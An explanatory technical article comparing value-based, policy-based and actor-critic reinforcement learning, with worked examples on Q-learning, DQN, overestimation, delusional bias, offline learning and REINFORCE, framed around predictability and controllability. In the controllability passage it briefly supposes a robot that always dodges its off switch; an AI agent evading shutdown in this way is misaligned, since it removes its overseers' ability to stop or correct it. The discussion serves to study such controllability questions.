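# Value-based, policy-based and actor-critic reinforcement learning: implicit and explicit policies and what they mean for safety

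## What is the difference between an implicit and an explicit policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent has to find out which actions earn high rewards by trying many of them, because nobody shows it the right ones. According to Sutton and Barto (2018) in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, the main difference from other kinds of machine learning is that the feedback rates the action the agent took but doesn't show whether a better one was available.

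An agent has an implicit policy if it stores estimates of how good each action is and compares them whenever it has to act. The policy is implicit because the agent's behaviour exists only as a consequence of those estimates. An agent with an explicit policy stores the behaviour itself, as a table or neural network that takes in a situation and outputs an action, or a probability for each action. It is hard to tell whether this difference matters for safety, because other differences usually accompany it. Agents that store estimates usually also act on the single best estimate, and often learn from different data, so the effects of either can easily be mistaken for effects of how the policy is stored.

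### States, returns and values

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. At each time step the agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and whose state is its battery level, either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also go back to its charger. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery runs out, somebody has to rescue the robot, and it receives a reward of −3.

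The textbook leaves the other quantities as symbols, so this example assumes values for them. Searching brings in two cans on average, and waiting brings in one. A search that starts with a high battery leaves it low half the time, and a search that starts with a low battery ends in a rescue half the time.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi(a|s)$. "Search when high, recharge when low" is a policy, with all its probabilities at 0 or 1. The *return* is the sum of future rewards, usually with a discount:

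$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If it is below 1, the sum stays finite even for a robot that never stops working, and later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a can that arrives ten steps later than another is worth about a third as much.

The *state value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. The *advantage*, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

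Under the robot's policy above, recharging earns nothing and leads to a high battery, so $V(\text{low}) = 0.9\,V(\text{high})$. Searching on a high battery earns two cans and then leads to either state with equal probability, so $V(\text{high}) = 2 + 0.9\,[\tfrac12 V(\text{high}) + \tfrac12 V(\text{low})]$. Solving these equations gives values of about 13.8 for a high battery and 12.4 for a low one. With the battery low, the action values are 12.4 for recharging, 12.2 for waiting and 11.3 for searching, and the advantages are 0, −0.2 and −1.1. Recharging has the highest value, although it brings in no cans on that step. The difference between the best and second-best action values, called the *action gap*, is only about a quarter of a can.

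### Three families, and where the names come from

An agent that has stored those three action values needs nothing else in order to act. It looks up the numbers for the current state and takes the largest:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

This is the *greedy policy*, and Martin (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives this formula for how a value-based agent turns values into behaviour. A *policy-based* agent instead stores a policy with its own adjustable parameters $\theta$, written $\pi(a|s,\theta)$, and training changes those parameters directly. An *actor-critic* agent has both an explicit policy, called the actor, and a learned value function, called the critic, which guides the actor's training.

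The word "implicit" seems to have spread from David Silver's teaching slides. *Lecture 7* of his course at University College London sorts agents by what they learn. Value-based agents learn a value function and have an implicit policy, policy-based agents learn a policy and no value function, and actor-critic agents learn both. Brigato's *Reinforcement Learning* reproduces this scheme and dates it to Silver's 2015 course, and McGill University (2023) teaches it in nearly the same words. Silver contrasted "implicit" with "learnt", but "explicit" is a clearer opposite because value-based agents also learn their behaviour.

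A value-based agent has a policy in the defined sense, a rule from states to action probabilities, but doesn't store it. Anyone can write the policy down by comparing the values of the actions in every state. COMP90054's *Appendix (Reference Topics)*, part of a university course on planning, therefore goes too far when it lists value-based agents under "No Policy (Implicit)".

The distinction is older than the terms "implicit policy" and "explicit policy". In *Policy Gradient Methods with Function Approximation*, a set of slides on a 1999 paper by Sutton and three colleagues, Igel and Harandizadeh describe the "standard approach" as estimating a value function and then defining a greedy policy on top of it. Sutton and Barto make the same distinction in their chapter on policy gradients, where they write of the methods that fill most of the book up to that point that "their policies would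 not even exist without the action-value estimates".

In code the difference can be very small. Fuge (2025), in *Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trains both kinds of agent on Acrobot, a simulated two-link arm that must swing its lower end up to a given height using one of three torques at the joint. The value-based agent is a small neural network that turns six measurements of the arm into three numbers. The policy-based agent is the same network with one more operation at the end, which turns the three numbers into probabilities. Training gives the outputs of the two networks different meanings. In the value-based network, each output is a forecast of the return from one action, and the program takes the action with the highest forecast. In the policy-based network, the outputs are only the probabilities with which the program picks each action at random, and they don't predict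 return.

Explicit policies have practical advantages unrelated to safety. Finding the largest of three action values takes almost no computation, but a robot arm may have infinitely many possible torques. Harvard's *Policy Gradient Methods* points out that finding the best torque then means solving an optimisation problem each time the agent acts, even if the action values are nearly right. An explicit policy can output the torque directly.

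### How abruptly behaviour changes

A small change to one estimate can completely reverse a greedy agent's behaviour in a state. Suppose the agent estimates the value of action 1 at 1.0 and action 2 at 0.9, so it takes action 1 every time. If further training raises the second estimate to 1.01, the agent switches to action 2 every time.

Many explicit policies use a different rule, the *softmax*. The agent holds a number $h(s,a)$ for each action, its preference, and converts preferences into probabilities:

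$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{e^{h(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{h(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The *temperature* $\tau$ sets how strongly the probabilities favour the action with the highest number. At a high temperature, all actions are nearly equally likely, and as the temperature falls towards zero, the softmax approaches the greedy rule. With preferences of 1.0 and 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the agent takes action 1 with probability 52.5%. After the same change of 0.11, that probability is 49.75%.

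This comparison changed both the storage and the selection rule, so the difference in storage may not be why explicit policies look much better behaved. Here are the same two numbers under four selection rules, including ε-greedy, which picks at random among all the actions on a small fraction ε of steps and makes the greedy choice on the rest.

| Selection rule | Probability of action 1 before | Probability of action 1 after |
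|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 52.5% | 49.75% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.01 | 99.995% | 27% |

The abruptness comes from how the agent selects actions, not from where it keeps its policy. The table would be the same whether 1.0 and 0.9 were stored action values or stored preferences. Lecture notes from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, list softmax beside greedy and ε-greedy as ways to act on learned values, so a value-based agent can behave like the third row. An explicit policy can behave like the first row if its operators always run the most probable action instead of drawing one at random.

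With two actions, the softmax probability of an action changes at a rate of $p(1-p)/\tau$ per unit of its preference, which is at most $1/(4\tau)$. At a temperature of 1, a shift of 0.11 in the preference can therefore move the probability by at most 2.75 percentage points, whatever its starting value. At a temperature of 0.01, the bound is 275 percentage points, which has no effect because a probability can't change by more than 100.

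Sutton and Barto's well-known argument for policy-based methods holds for the two cases they compare, but not for explicit and implicit policies in general. They write that action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters of an explicit policy, while under ε-greedy selection an arbitrarily small change in the estimated action values can change them dramatically. They attribute the stronger convergence guarantees of policy-gradient methods largely to this difference. Probabilities that change smoothly can still change quickly, as the last row of the table shows.

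A softmax policy can behave differently depending on whether it uses action values or learned preferences. Training pulls action-value estimates towards the true values. If the true values of two actions are 1.0 and 0.9, a softmax over perfect estimates at temperature 1 chooses the better action 52.5% of the time, and that probability rises only if someone lowers the temperature. Preferences have no true values to converge to. Sutton and Barto point out that where one action is best, training keeps raising its preference relative to the others, as far as the parameterisation allows, so an explicit softmax policy can become almost deterministic without any change in temperature.

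Suppose it has got to where the preferences are 10 apart. It takes action 1 with probability 99.995%, the same figure as the low-temperature softmax in the table. Raise the second preference by 0.11 and the figure is still 99.995%, where the low-temperature agent dropped to 27%. No realistic test of behaviour in that state would have told the two agents apart beforehand. (How far one training update really moves the numbers is another matter, and a shift that is small for a value estimate need not be typical for a preference.)

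### Stored how, random or not, and learned from whose behaviour

Whether a policy is implicit or explicit is often confused with whether it is deterministic or random. A greedy policy is deterministic, except when actions tie, and a softmax policy is random. Both implicit and explicit policies can be of either type. For example, ε-greedy and softmax selection make an implicit policy random, while DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a method common in robotics, trains an explicit policy that outputs exactly one action for each state.

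Explicit policies make better use of randomness because learning can adjust how random they are, whereas ε-greedy selection adds a fixed amount. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent must get through a corridor of three squares that all look the same to it. It receives a reward of −1 per step, and the left and right controls are swapped in the middle square. An ε-greedy agent must favour the same direction in every square. With ε at 0.1, its expected return is worse than −44 if it favours right and worse than −82 if it favours left. An agent that can learn any probability ends up going right about 59% of the time and gets about −11.6.

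The other distinction is between on-policy and off-policy learning. Sutton and Barto call the policy the agent is learning about the target policy, and the one that produces its experience the behaviour policy. Learning is *on-policy* when these are the same and *off-policy* when they differ. For example, the can-collecting robot might explore with an ε-greedy policy, so it sometimes searches on a low battery and needs a rescue. On-policy learning estimates the value of its behaviour including these mistakes. Off-policy learning can use the same experience to estimate the value of the greedy policy, which never makes them. Off-policy methods can also learn from the records of a human expert or a conventional controller, provided those records include, at least occasionally, every action the target policy would take.

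Q-learning and Sarsa both store action values. Q-learning updates each estimate as if the agent will next take the action with the highest estimated value, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next. Zhang (2024) therefore labels Sarsa on-policy and Q-learning off-policy. REINFORCE is the classic policy-gradient method. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic) are more recent and train an actor with the help of a critic.

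| Algorithm | Policy | Action selection in training | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Implicit | Usually ε-greedy; the target policy is greedy | Off-policy |
| Sarsa | Implicit | Usually ε-greedy | On-policy |
| REINFORCE | Explicit | Random draw from the policy | On-policy |
| PPO | Explicit, with a critic | Random draw from the policy | On-policy, nearly |
| SAC | Explicit, with critics | Random draw from the policy | Off-policy |

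PPO is only nearly on-policy because it makes several updates from each batch of experience, and after the first update the data come from a slightly outdated policy. Sigaud, in *Wrap-up, Take Home Messages*, says that being off-policy is always a matter of degree and that no deep reinforcement-learning algorithm is fully off-policy. He also counts SAC as value-based, despite its actor, because its derivation starts from the critic.

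### Predictability and controllability

*Predictability* is how well people can predict from current tests what an agent will do after more training or in new states. *Controllability* is how reliably people can limit, correct or stop the agent without the agent learning to work against them. An agent can have either without the other. For example, a robot that always dodges its off switch is highly predictable, but people can't reliably stop it.

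It arguably matters whether a policy is stored implicitly or explicitly. An implicit policy has no parameters of its own that engineers could hold steady. Training adjusts the value estimates to make them more accurate, and behaviour changes whenever a different action comes to have the highest estimate, even if nobody intended the change. When the robot's battery is low, an error of a quarter of a can is enough to make it wait instead of recharge. However, a tester can use the estimates to find the action gap and see which decisions are close. With an explicit policy, engineers can measure and limit how much the action probabilities change in an update, but without a critic they have no estimate of the return each alternative would have brought.

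The link to controllability is less direct. People can correct an agent by rewriting what it has stored, and rewriting preferences is different from rewriting forecasts of return. They can also replace its action with another, and what the agent then learns from the episode depends a good deal on whose behaviour it is learning about. This is the on-policy or off-policy question again, which is separate from the question of what the agent stores. The two are easy to confuse because Q-learning, the textbook example of a value-based method, is off-policy, while REINFORCE, the textbook example of a policy-based one, is on-policy.

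## How does a value-based agent learn, and where does its behaviour come from?

Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, moves an agent's estimates towards the *optimal action values*. These are written $Q^*(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. They satisfy the *Bellman optimality equation*:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

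Here $r$ is the reward and $s'$ is the next state. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The can-collecting robot's value of 12.4 for recharging fits this rule.

An agent that knew every probability in its environment could solve this equation directly. A learning agent has only its experience, so it corrects its estimates one transition at a time.

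### One transition, two updates

Q-learning changes the estimate for the action just taken by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

and Sarsa by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

where $a'$ in the Sarsa update is the action the agent really takes next. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The bracket is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error: the gap between the current estimate and a target made of the reward and another estimate. Updating one estimate towards another in this way is *bootstrapping*.

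Suppose the robot searches on a high battery, collects two cans and ends up with a low battery. Its current estimate for that search is 10. For the low battery, its estimates are 10 for recharging, 9 for waiting and 6 for searching. It happens to explore on the next step and searches again. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the two methods do this:

| | Target | TD error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
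| Q-learning | 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11.0 | +1.0 | 10.10 |
| Sarsa | 2 + 0.9 × 6 = 7.4 | −2.6 | 9.74 |

The same experience raises one estimate and lowers the other. Had the robot recharged instead, the two updates would have been identical.

Different learning targets can lead to different behaviour. In an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent has to walk the length of a cliff, with a penalty of 100 for stepping off, and 10% of its steps are exploratory. Q-learning learns the shortest route, right along the edge, and the agent sometimes falls when it explores. Sarsa learns a longer route further from the edge, because its estimates include the penalties for exploratory falls, and it earns more reward during training. Both agents have implicit policies and use the same rule for choosing actions, so the difference in their behaviour comes from the learning target.

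### From a table to a network: DQN

A robot with two battery levels needs a table with a handful of entries. A video game has far too many possible screens for a table, so the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced in 2013 for Atari games, uses a neural network that takes in the screen and outputs a value for each action. Training repeats this cycle:

1. The agent makes an ε-greedy choice based on the network's outputs.
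2. The program adds the transition (state, action, reward, next state) to a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience.
3. It draws a random batch of transitions from the buffer. Many of them date from earlier versions of the policy.
4. For each one it computes a target, using a second network called the *target network* to estimate the value of the next state.
5. It adjusts the main network to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the targets.
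6. From time to time it copies the main network's weights into the target network.

The replay buffer lets the agent learn from each experience many times and breaks up long runs of nearly identical frames. The target network addresses a feedback loop. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy determines the data, the data determine the targets, the targets change the network, and the network changes the policy. Keeping the target network fixed for a while slows this loop.

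A later version adds *double Q-learning*, in which the main network picks the best next action but the target network supplies its value. Suppose the main network rates two next actions at 5.0 and 5.2, and the target network rates them at 5.1 and 4.6. Ordinary DQN would use 5.1, the highest value from the target network. Double DQN picks the second action, which the main network rates higher, and uses the target network's value for it, 4.6.

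### Small errors that matter and large errors that don't

The training loss measures how far the estimated values are from their targets, but a greedy agent's behaviour depends only on which value is highest. When the robot's battery is low, the true values are 12.4 for recharging, 12.2 for waiting and 11.3 for searching. Suppose one network estimates 12.2, 12.3 and 11.3. Its mean squared error is about 0.017, and the robot waits when it should recharge. Another network estimates 22.4, 22.2 and 21.3. Its mean squared error is 100, about 6,000 times larger, but the robot correctly recharges.

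If every estimate is within $\delta$ of the truth, the greedy choice is guaranteed to be right only where the action gap is larger than $2\delta$. Where the gap is smaller, the agent may choose wrongly, but it loses at most $2\delta$ of return in that state. This bound is reassuring only if the reward covers everything people care about. The returns from waiting and recharging differ by a quarter of a can, but waiting leaves the robot standing in a corridor, while recharging sends it back to its charger. If the corridor is a fire exit and the reward ignores fire exits, an error too small to notice in the training loss can determine whether the robot blocks the exit.

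Squared error also gives no extra weight to states where the top two values are close. A network may spend most of its capacity getting large values right in states where the choice is obvious. (How often training really flips such choices is a question for the later section on policy churn.)

### Why the maximum is too high

Suppose ten actions in a state all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.54 because taking the maximum selects the most positive error. Q-learning uses this maximum in its targets, so at a discount of 0.9, the estimate for the action leading to that state will be about 1.39 too high on average, and the error can spread to earlier states.

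Double Q-learning reduces this overestimation by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to evaluate it. If the two sets are independent, the average in this example is 0. In DQN the correction is only partial, because the target network is an older copy of the main network and shares many of its errors.

*Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) identifies the action gap as a central factor in the bias. If two actions are equally good and each value estimate has a standard normal error, the maximum estimate is too high by 0.56 on average. If one action is better by 3, the bias drops below 0.01, because the errors rarely change which action has the highest estimate.

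In practice, overestimation is larger for actions with noisy estimates, which are often the ones the agent has tried least. This can change which action a greedy agent chooses, whereas raising every action's value equally would not.

### The deadly triad

Value estimates can also grow without limit when an agent combines function approximation (a network or formula shared between states, instead of a table), bootstrapping and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto call this combination the "deadly triad", and DQN uses all three.

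A two-state example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy shows how value estimates can diverge. Every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. The approximator has a single weight $w$, and it estimates the first state's value as $w$ and the second's as $2w$. The first state leads to the second. If $w = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is higher than its current estimate of 1, so the update raises $w$. This also raises the second state's estimate, and with it the next target. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ grows by 8% each time this update is repeated and is above 2,000 after 100 updates.

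That happens if training updates only the first state. An agent learning on-policy would visit the second state several times for each visit to the first, and the updates from those visits would pull $w$ back to 0. If the values were stored in a table, raising one wouldn't raise the other. A target network slows the growth in this example but doesn't stop it.

To see how often this happens in practice, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 settings per game and three runs of each. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. With plain Q-learning targets, 61% of runs produced estimates beyond that limit. Estimates often rose above a million, then usually fell back below 100. They did not grow without bound in any of the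 runs.

The target network improved stability most. A variant that corrected for overestimation but bootstrapped from the main network still exceeded the limit in 33% of runs, while the two methods that bootstrapped from a target network were the most stable. Bootstrapping after several steps of real reward also improved stability. Larger networks were less stable, although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected the opposite because larger networks can distinguish between states.

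Value learning can diverge when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, whether the agent's policy is implicit or explicit. DQN, which has an implicit policy, combines all three, and so do the critics in SAC, which has an explicit one. Sarsa's policy is also implicit, but it avoids this combination because it learns from on-policy data.

### Delusional bias

In 2018 Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier identified a problem more closely related to implicit policies. Q-learning computes the target for each transition separately, as if the agent will take the best action in the next state. A network of limited size may be unable to represent a policy that takes all of these best actions.

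A robot passes through room A and then room B. Searching earns 10 in each room, and moving on without searching earns nothing. The network is so small that some weights make the robot search in A and others make it search in B, but no weights make it do both. At one point in training, the weights make the robot search in B, and the update for A includes the 10 from B. Later, the weights make it search in A, and the update for the entrance includes both rewards. The entrance's value then moves towards 20 (ignoring the discount), although no policy the network can represent earns more than 10.

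Lu and colleagues called this *delusional bias*. They showed that it can cause values to diverge and the policy to cycle, and can prevent Q-learning from finding the best policy its network can represent. Their remedy tracked which action choices each estimate relied on and ruled out incompatible ones, but it worked only with tables of values.

A cheaper version came from Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*. Their method records the action each past target assumed and penalises the network when it later gives another action in that state a higher value:

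$$\sum_{a'} \max\left(0,\; Q(s',a') - Q(s',\sigma(s'))\right)$$

Here $\sigma(s')$ is the action assumed earlier. The penalty depends on the order of the values and is zero as long as the assumed action still has the highest value. Adding the penalty improved results on several Atari games, some dramatically, which suggests that delusional bias occurs in practice as well as in constructed examples.

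Su and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods may not have this problem. A policy network can always represent the explicit policy it defines, so an agent that evaluates that policy doesn't rely on an impossible combination of choices.

### Too many actions, or too little data

When a robot arm's torques are continuous, the highest-valued action is hard to find. The arm needs to find it every time it acts, and Q-learning also needs the maximum value for every target in every training batch. Rounding the torques off doesn't help much, because an arm with seven joints and ten settings per joint still has ten million combinations.

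*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to train a second network that outputs an action directly and use its output in place of the maximum. The agent then has an explicit policy, and its behaviour depends on how well that network has learned to find high-value actions. Another solution, which keeps the policy implicit, is to draw a few candidate actions from a model that imitates past behaviour and take the one with the highest value.

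Candidates that resemble past behaviour have a further advantage when the agent learns *offline*, from a fixed set of records. An agent that interacts with its environment eventually tries an action it has overrated, gets a lower return than it predicted and lowers the estimate, but an offline agent can't do this. Suppose the robot's records contain no searches on a low battery. The network generalises from successful searches on a high battery and outputs 15 for searching on a low one, compared with 12 for recharging and 11 for waiting. The maximum puts that 15 into the target for every transition that leads to a low battery. The records contain nothing to correct the estimate, so the deployed robot keeps searching on a low battery and running it flat.

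Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s, a_{\text{recorded}})$$

Reducing the first term lowers all the action values, but mostly the highest. With estimates of 15, 12 and 11, about 94% of the reduction applies to the unsupported 15. The second term raises the value of the recorded action, here recharging. The agent therefore needs good evidence before it departs from recorded behaviour.

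The values are now deliberately too low in places, so a tester can't read them as plain forecasts of return. An action with a low value may be bad, or it may just be missing from the data.

### Does Q-learning scale to long tasks?

Many researchers considered value-based methods too erratic to improve reliably with more data and computing power. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, tested this on simulated control tasks. They varied $\sigma$, the number of training updates per transition collected, and found that the data needed to reach a given return follows a simple law:

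$$D(\sigma) \approx D_{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The constants $\beta$ and $\alpha$ come from small runs (this $\alpha$ isn't the learning rate). Rybkin and colleagues could predict from such runs how much data and computation larger runs would need to reach a given score. Two agents with the same score can still behave differently, so this predictability is narrower than the kind that matters for safety.

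Network size has a less consistent effect. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, found that larger networks had lower TD errors on transitions held out from training. With small networks, larger training batches reduced the error on the training data but often increased it on the held-out data. To find out why, they trained an extra network only to copy the main network's targets. When a small main network produced the targets, the extra network did poorly on held-out data whatever its own size, so poor targets were the main cause. Fu and colleagues measured something different from van Hasselt and colleagues and used newer networks designed to stay stable as they grow, which may explain why the two groups' results look opposite. However, *TQL* (2026) reports that larger value networks often perform worse and, in transformers, traces this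 to a collapse of the attention mechanism.

Seohong Park's essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) argues that current Q-learning doesn't scale to long tasks, meaning those that need more than about 100 meaningful decisions. Park points out that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning, including AlphaGo and the training of language models to reason, didn't rely on one-step TD learning from old data. The main evidence comes from *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), which tested standard offline methods on four difficult simulated robot tasks, using up to a billion transitions, 1,000 times the usual amount. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely at the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes. Enlarging the networks to 591 million parameters wasn't enough either.

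Park and colleagues looked for the cause with a simulated combination lock. The agent has to choose the right action in each of up to 4,096 states in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. They compared ordinary DQN with a version that adds up 64 real rewards before it bootstraps. The two had similar TD errors, but ordinary DQN learned much less accurate values, especially in states far from the goal.

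Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, give a short derivation of why this happens. Take a fixed sequence of states without discounting, and let $e_t$ be the amount by which the estimate at step $t$ differs from the reward plus the next estimate. The true values satisfy the same relation with no difference at all. The error in the value at step $t$ is therefore exactly the sum of all the later differences:

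$$\epsilon_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + \dots + e_{H-1}$$

If these differences are random and mostly independent, the typical error in the first value is about $\sqrt{H \times L}$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $L$ is the mean squared TD error. With a typical difference of 0.1 per step and 4,000 steps, that error is about 6.3. If the differences all had the same sign, it would be 400. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the values at the start of a long task are right, and a tester who uses those values to judge which decisions are close could be badly misled.

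Less frequent bootstrapping shortens the sum but introduces another error. The recorded rewards depend on what the agent did at the time, so a good action followed by recorded mistakes gets too low a value. Both 2026 methods try to avoid this. Abraham and colleagues keep the one-step target and use longer sequences as a check. Acting optimally from a state can't be worse in expectation than following the recorded actions for a while and then acting optimally, so their method penalises values that violate this. Xu and colleagues extend a target through a recorded action only if the network values that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives.

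In tests by Xu and colleagues on six groups of simulated robot tasks, their basic method succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 62% for Abraham and colleagues' method and 49% for the best ordinary TD baseline. The basic method still used one-step targets 77% of the time, so most of the gain came from choosing well which targets to extend. These success rates include a period of online practice. After offline training alone, the method succeeded 40% of the time, and even with practice it succeeded only 28% of the time on the largest humanoid maze. Park's objection was about learning from existing data, and these results weaken it but don't remove it. Park has since moved away from TD learning. *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) proposes a divide-and-conquer method for long tasks.

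None of this shows that implicit policies cause failure on long tasks. Two of the methods that did badly in Park and colleagues' experiments, IQL and a variant of SAC, train explicit policies, and a third imitates the data without learning values. The only method that made some progress on all four tasks, SHARSA, draws possible subgoals from an imitation model and picks the one with the highest learned value, so its high-level policy is implicit. Unlike the methods that did badly, SHARSA bootstraps once every several steps and splits the task into subgoals.

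## How does a policy-gradient agent learn?

Policy-gradient methods run the agent, record the returns, and adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. They do not need to forecast returns, unlike Q-learning, which changes an agent's behaviour by improving its forecasts.

### Deriving the gradient

Let $\tau$ stand for a whole episode (every state, action and reward from start to finish) and $R(\tau)$ for its return, without discounting. The expected return of the policy is

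$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P(\tau|\theta)\, R(\tau)$$

The gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises $J$ fastest. Computing it from this sum would require every possible episode. However, the derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, so $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, and the gradient becomes an average that a program can estimate from a few episodes:

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau P(\tau|\theta)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P(\tau|\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log P(\tau|\theta)\right]$$

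The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on $\theta$, so they drop out:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t,\theta)\right]$$

Here $G_t$, the return from step $t$ onwards, replaces the return of the whole episode because an action can't affect earlier rewards. The course notes *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning* point out that we can compute this expression without knowing how the environment works.

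The *policy-gradient theorem* expresses the same result in terms of states and action values. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved it in this form:

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a|s,\theta)\, Q^\pi(s,a)$$

The weight $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the agent visits state $s$. A change in the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the gradient has no term for the derivative of $d^\pi$ because $Q^\pi$ already includes the consequences of where each action leads. A program can therefore estimate the gradient just by running the current policy.

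### REINFORCE, and one update by hand

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the REINFORCE algorithms and proved that their average update points in a direction that raises expected reward. The basic version repeats this cycle:

1. Run the current policy for an episode, drawing each action at random from its probabilities.
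2. For each step, add up the rewards from that step to the end, which gives $G_t$.
3. For each step, compute $\nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t,\theta)$, the direction that most increases the log-probability of the action taken.
4. Add $\alpha\, G_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t,\theta)$ to the parameters for every step, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
5. Discard the episode and start again with the new policy.

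Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, both with a preference of 0, so a softmax at temperature 1 gives each a probability of 50%. The agent draws A and receives a reward of 1. The derivative of $\log \pi(A)$ is $1 - \pi(A) = 0.5$ with respect to A's preference and $-\pi(B) = -0.5$ with respect to B's. With a step size of 0.1, the agent adds 0.1 × the reward × the derivative to each preference. The preferences become 0.05 and −0.05, and A's probability rises to $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 52.5%.

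A value-based agent could have reached the same behaviour. If both its value estimates start at 0, Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1 raises A's estimate to 0.1, and a softmax over 0.1 and 0 also gives a 52.5% probability of choosing A. The two agents' behaviour differs later because preferences, unlike value estimates, have no true values to converge to. If A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0, the value-based agent's probability of choosing A levels off at 73%, while the policy-gradient agent's approaches 100%.

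### Baselines

Now suppose A gives a reward of 101 and B gives 100. If the agent draws A first, its preferences for A and B move to 5.05 and −5.05. If it draws B first, they move to −5 and 5. Either way, one draw makes the agent almost certain to repeat that action, although the two rewards are nearly equal.

The remedy is to subtract a *baseline* from the return before the update. With a baseline of 100.5, drawing A gives +0.5 and raises A's preference by 0.025. Drawing B gives −0.5, which lowers B's preference by 0.025 and raises A's by the same amount. The average change in A's preference is 0.025 with or without the baseline, but without it the individual steps are +5.05 and −5.

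No baseline changes the average update, provided it doesn't depend on the action the agent drew. A baseline $b$ contributes

$$b \sum_a \pi(a|s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a|s) = b \sum_a \nabla \pi(a|s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline can still differ between states, and Sutton and colleagues suggest using the best available estimate of the state value $V^\pi(s)$. The return minus this baseline then estimates the advantage of the action taken. A learned estimate of this kind is a critic, which the next section covers.

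### Why the data must be fresh

The gradient is an average over episodes from the current policy. After an update, the old episodes come from a different policy, so their average no longer gives the right direction for the next update.

Reusing episodes can also greatly exaggerate the evidence they provide. If a program repeats the update from the first example 100 times, using only the one success with A, A's probability climbs from 50% to about 95%, even though the agent has no more evidence about A than it had after the first update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) reports that taking several gradient steps on the same episodes often produces "destructively large policy updates".

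A program can correct for old data by multiplying each sample by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. This *importance weighting* works well if the old and new policies are similar. To correct a whole episode, the program must multiply the ratios of all its steps, and the product can become enormous. Q-learning avoids this problem because its one-step target doesn't depend on how probable the recorded action was, so it can use a replay buffer.

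### Actions and states the agent stops trying

REINFORCE learns about an action's consequences only when the agent takes that action. In the example without a baseline, an agent that draws B first then chooses A with a probability of about 0.0045%. Each further draw of B gives a reward of 100 and lowers that probability. It halves after about 1,100 draws, and the agent has only about a 30% chance of trying A even once in the next million. Until it tries A, it cannot learn that A gives a higher reward. Its behaviour looks settled and is very easy to predict from tests, even though one random draw determined it.

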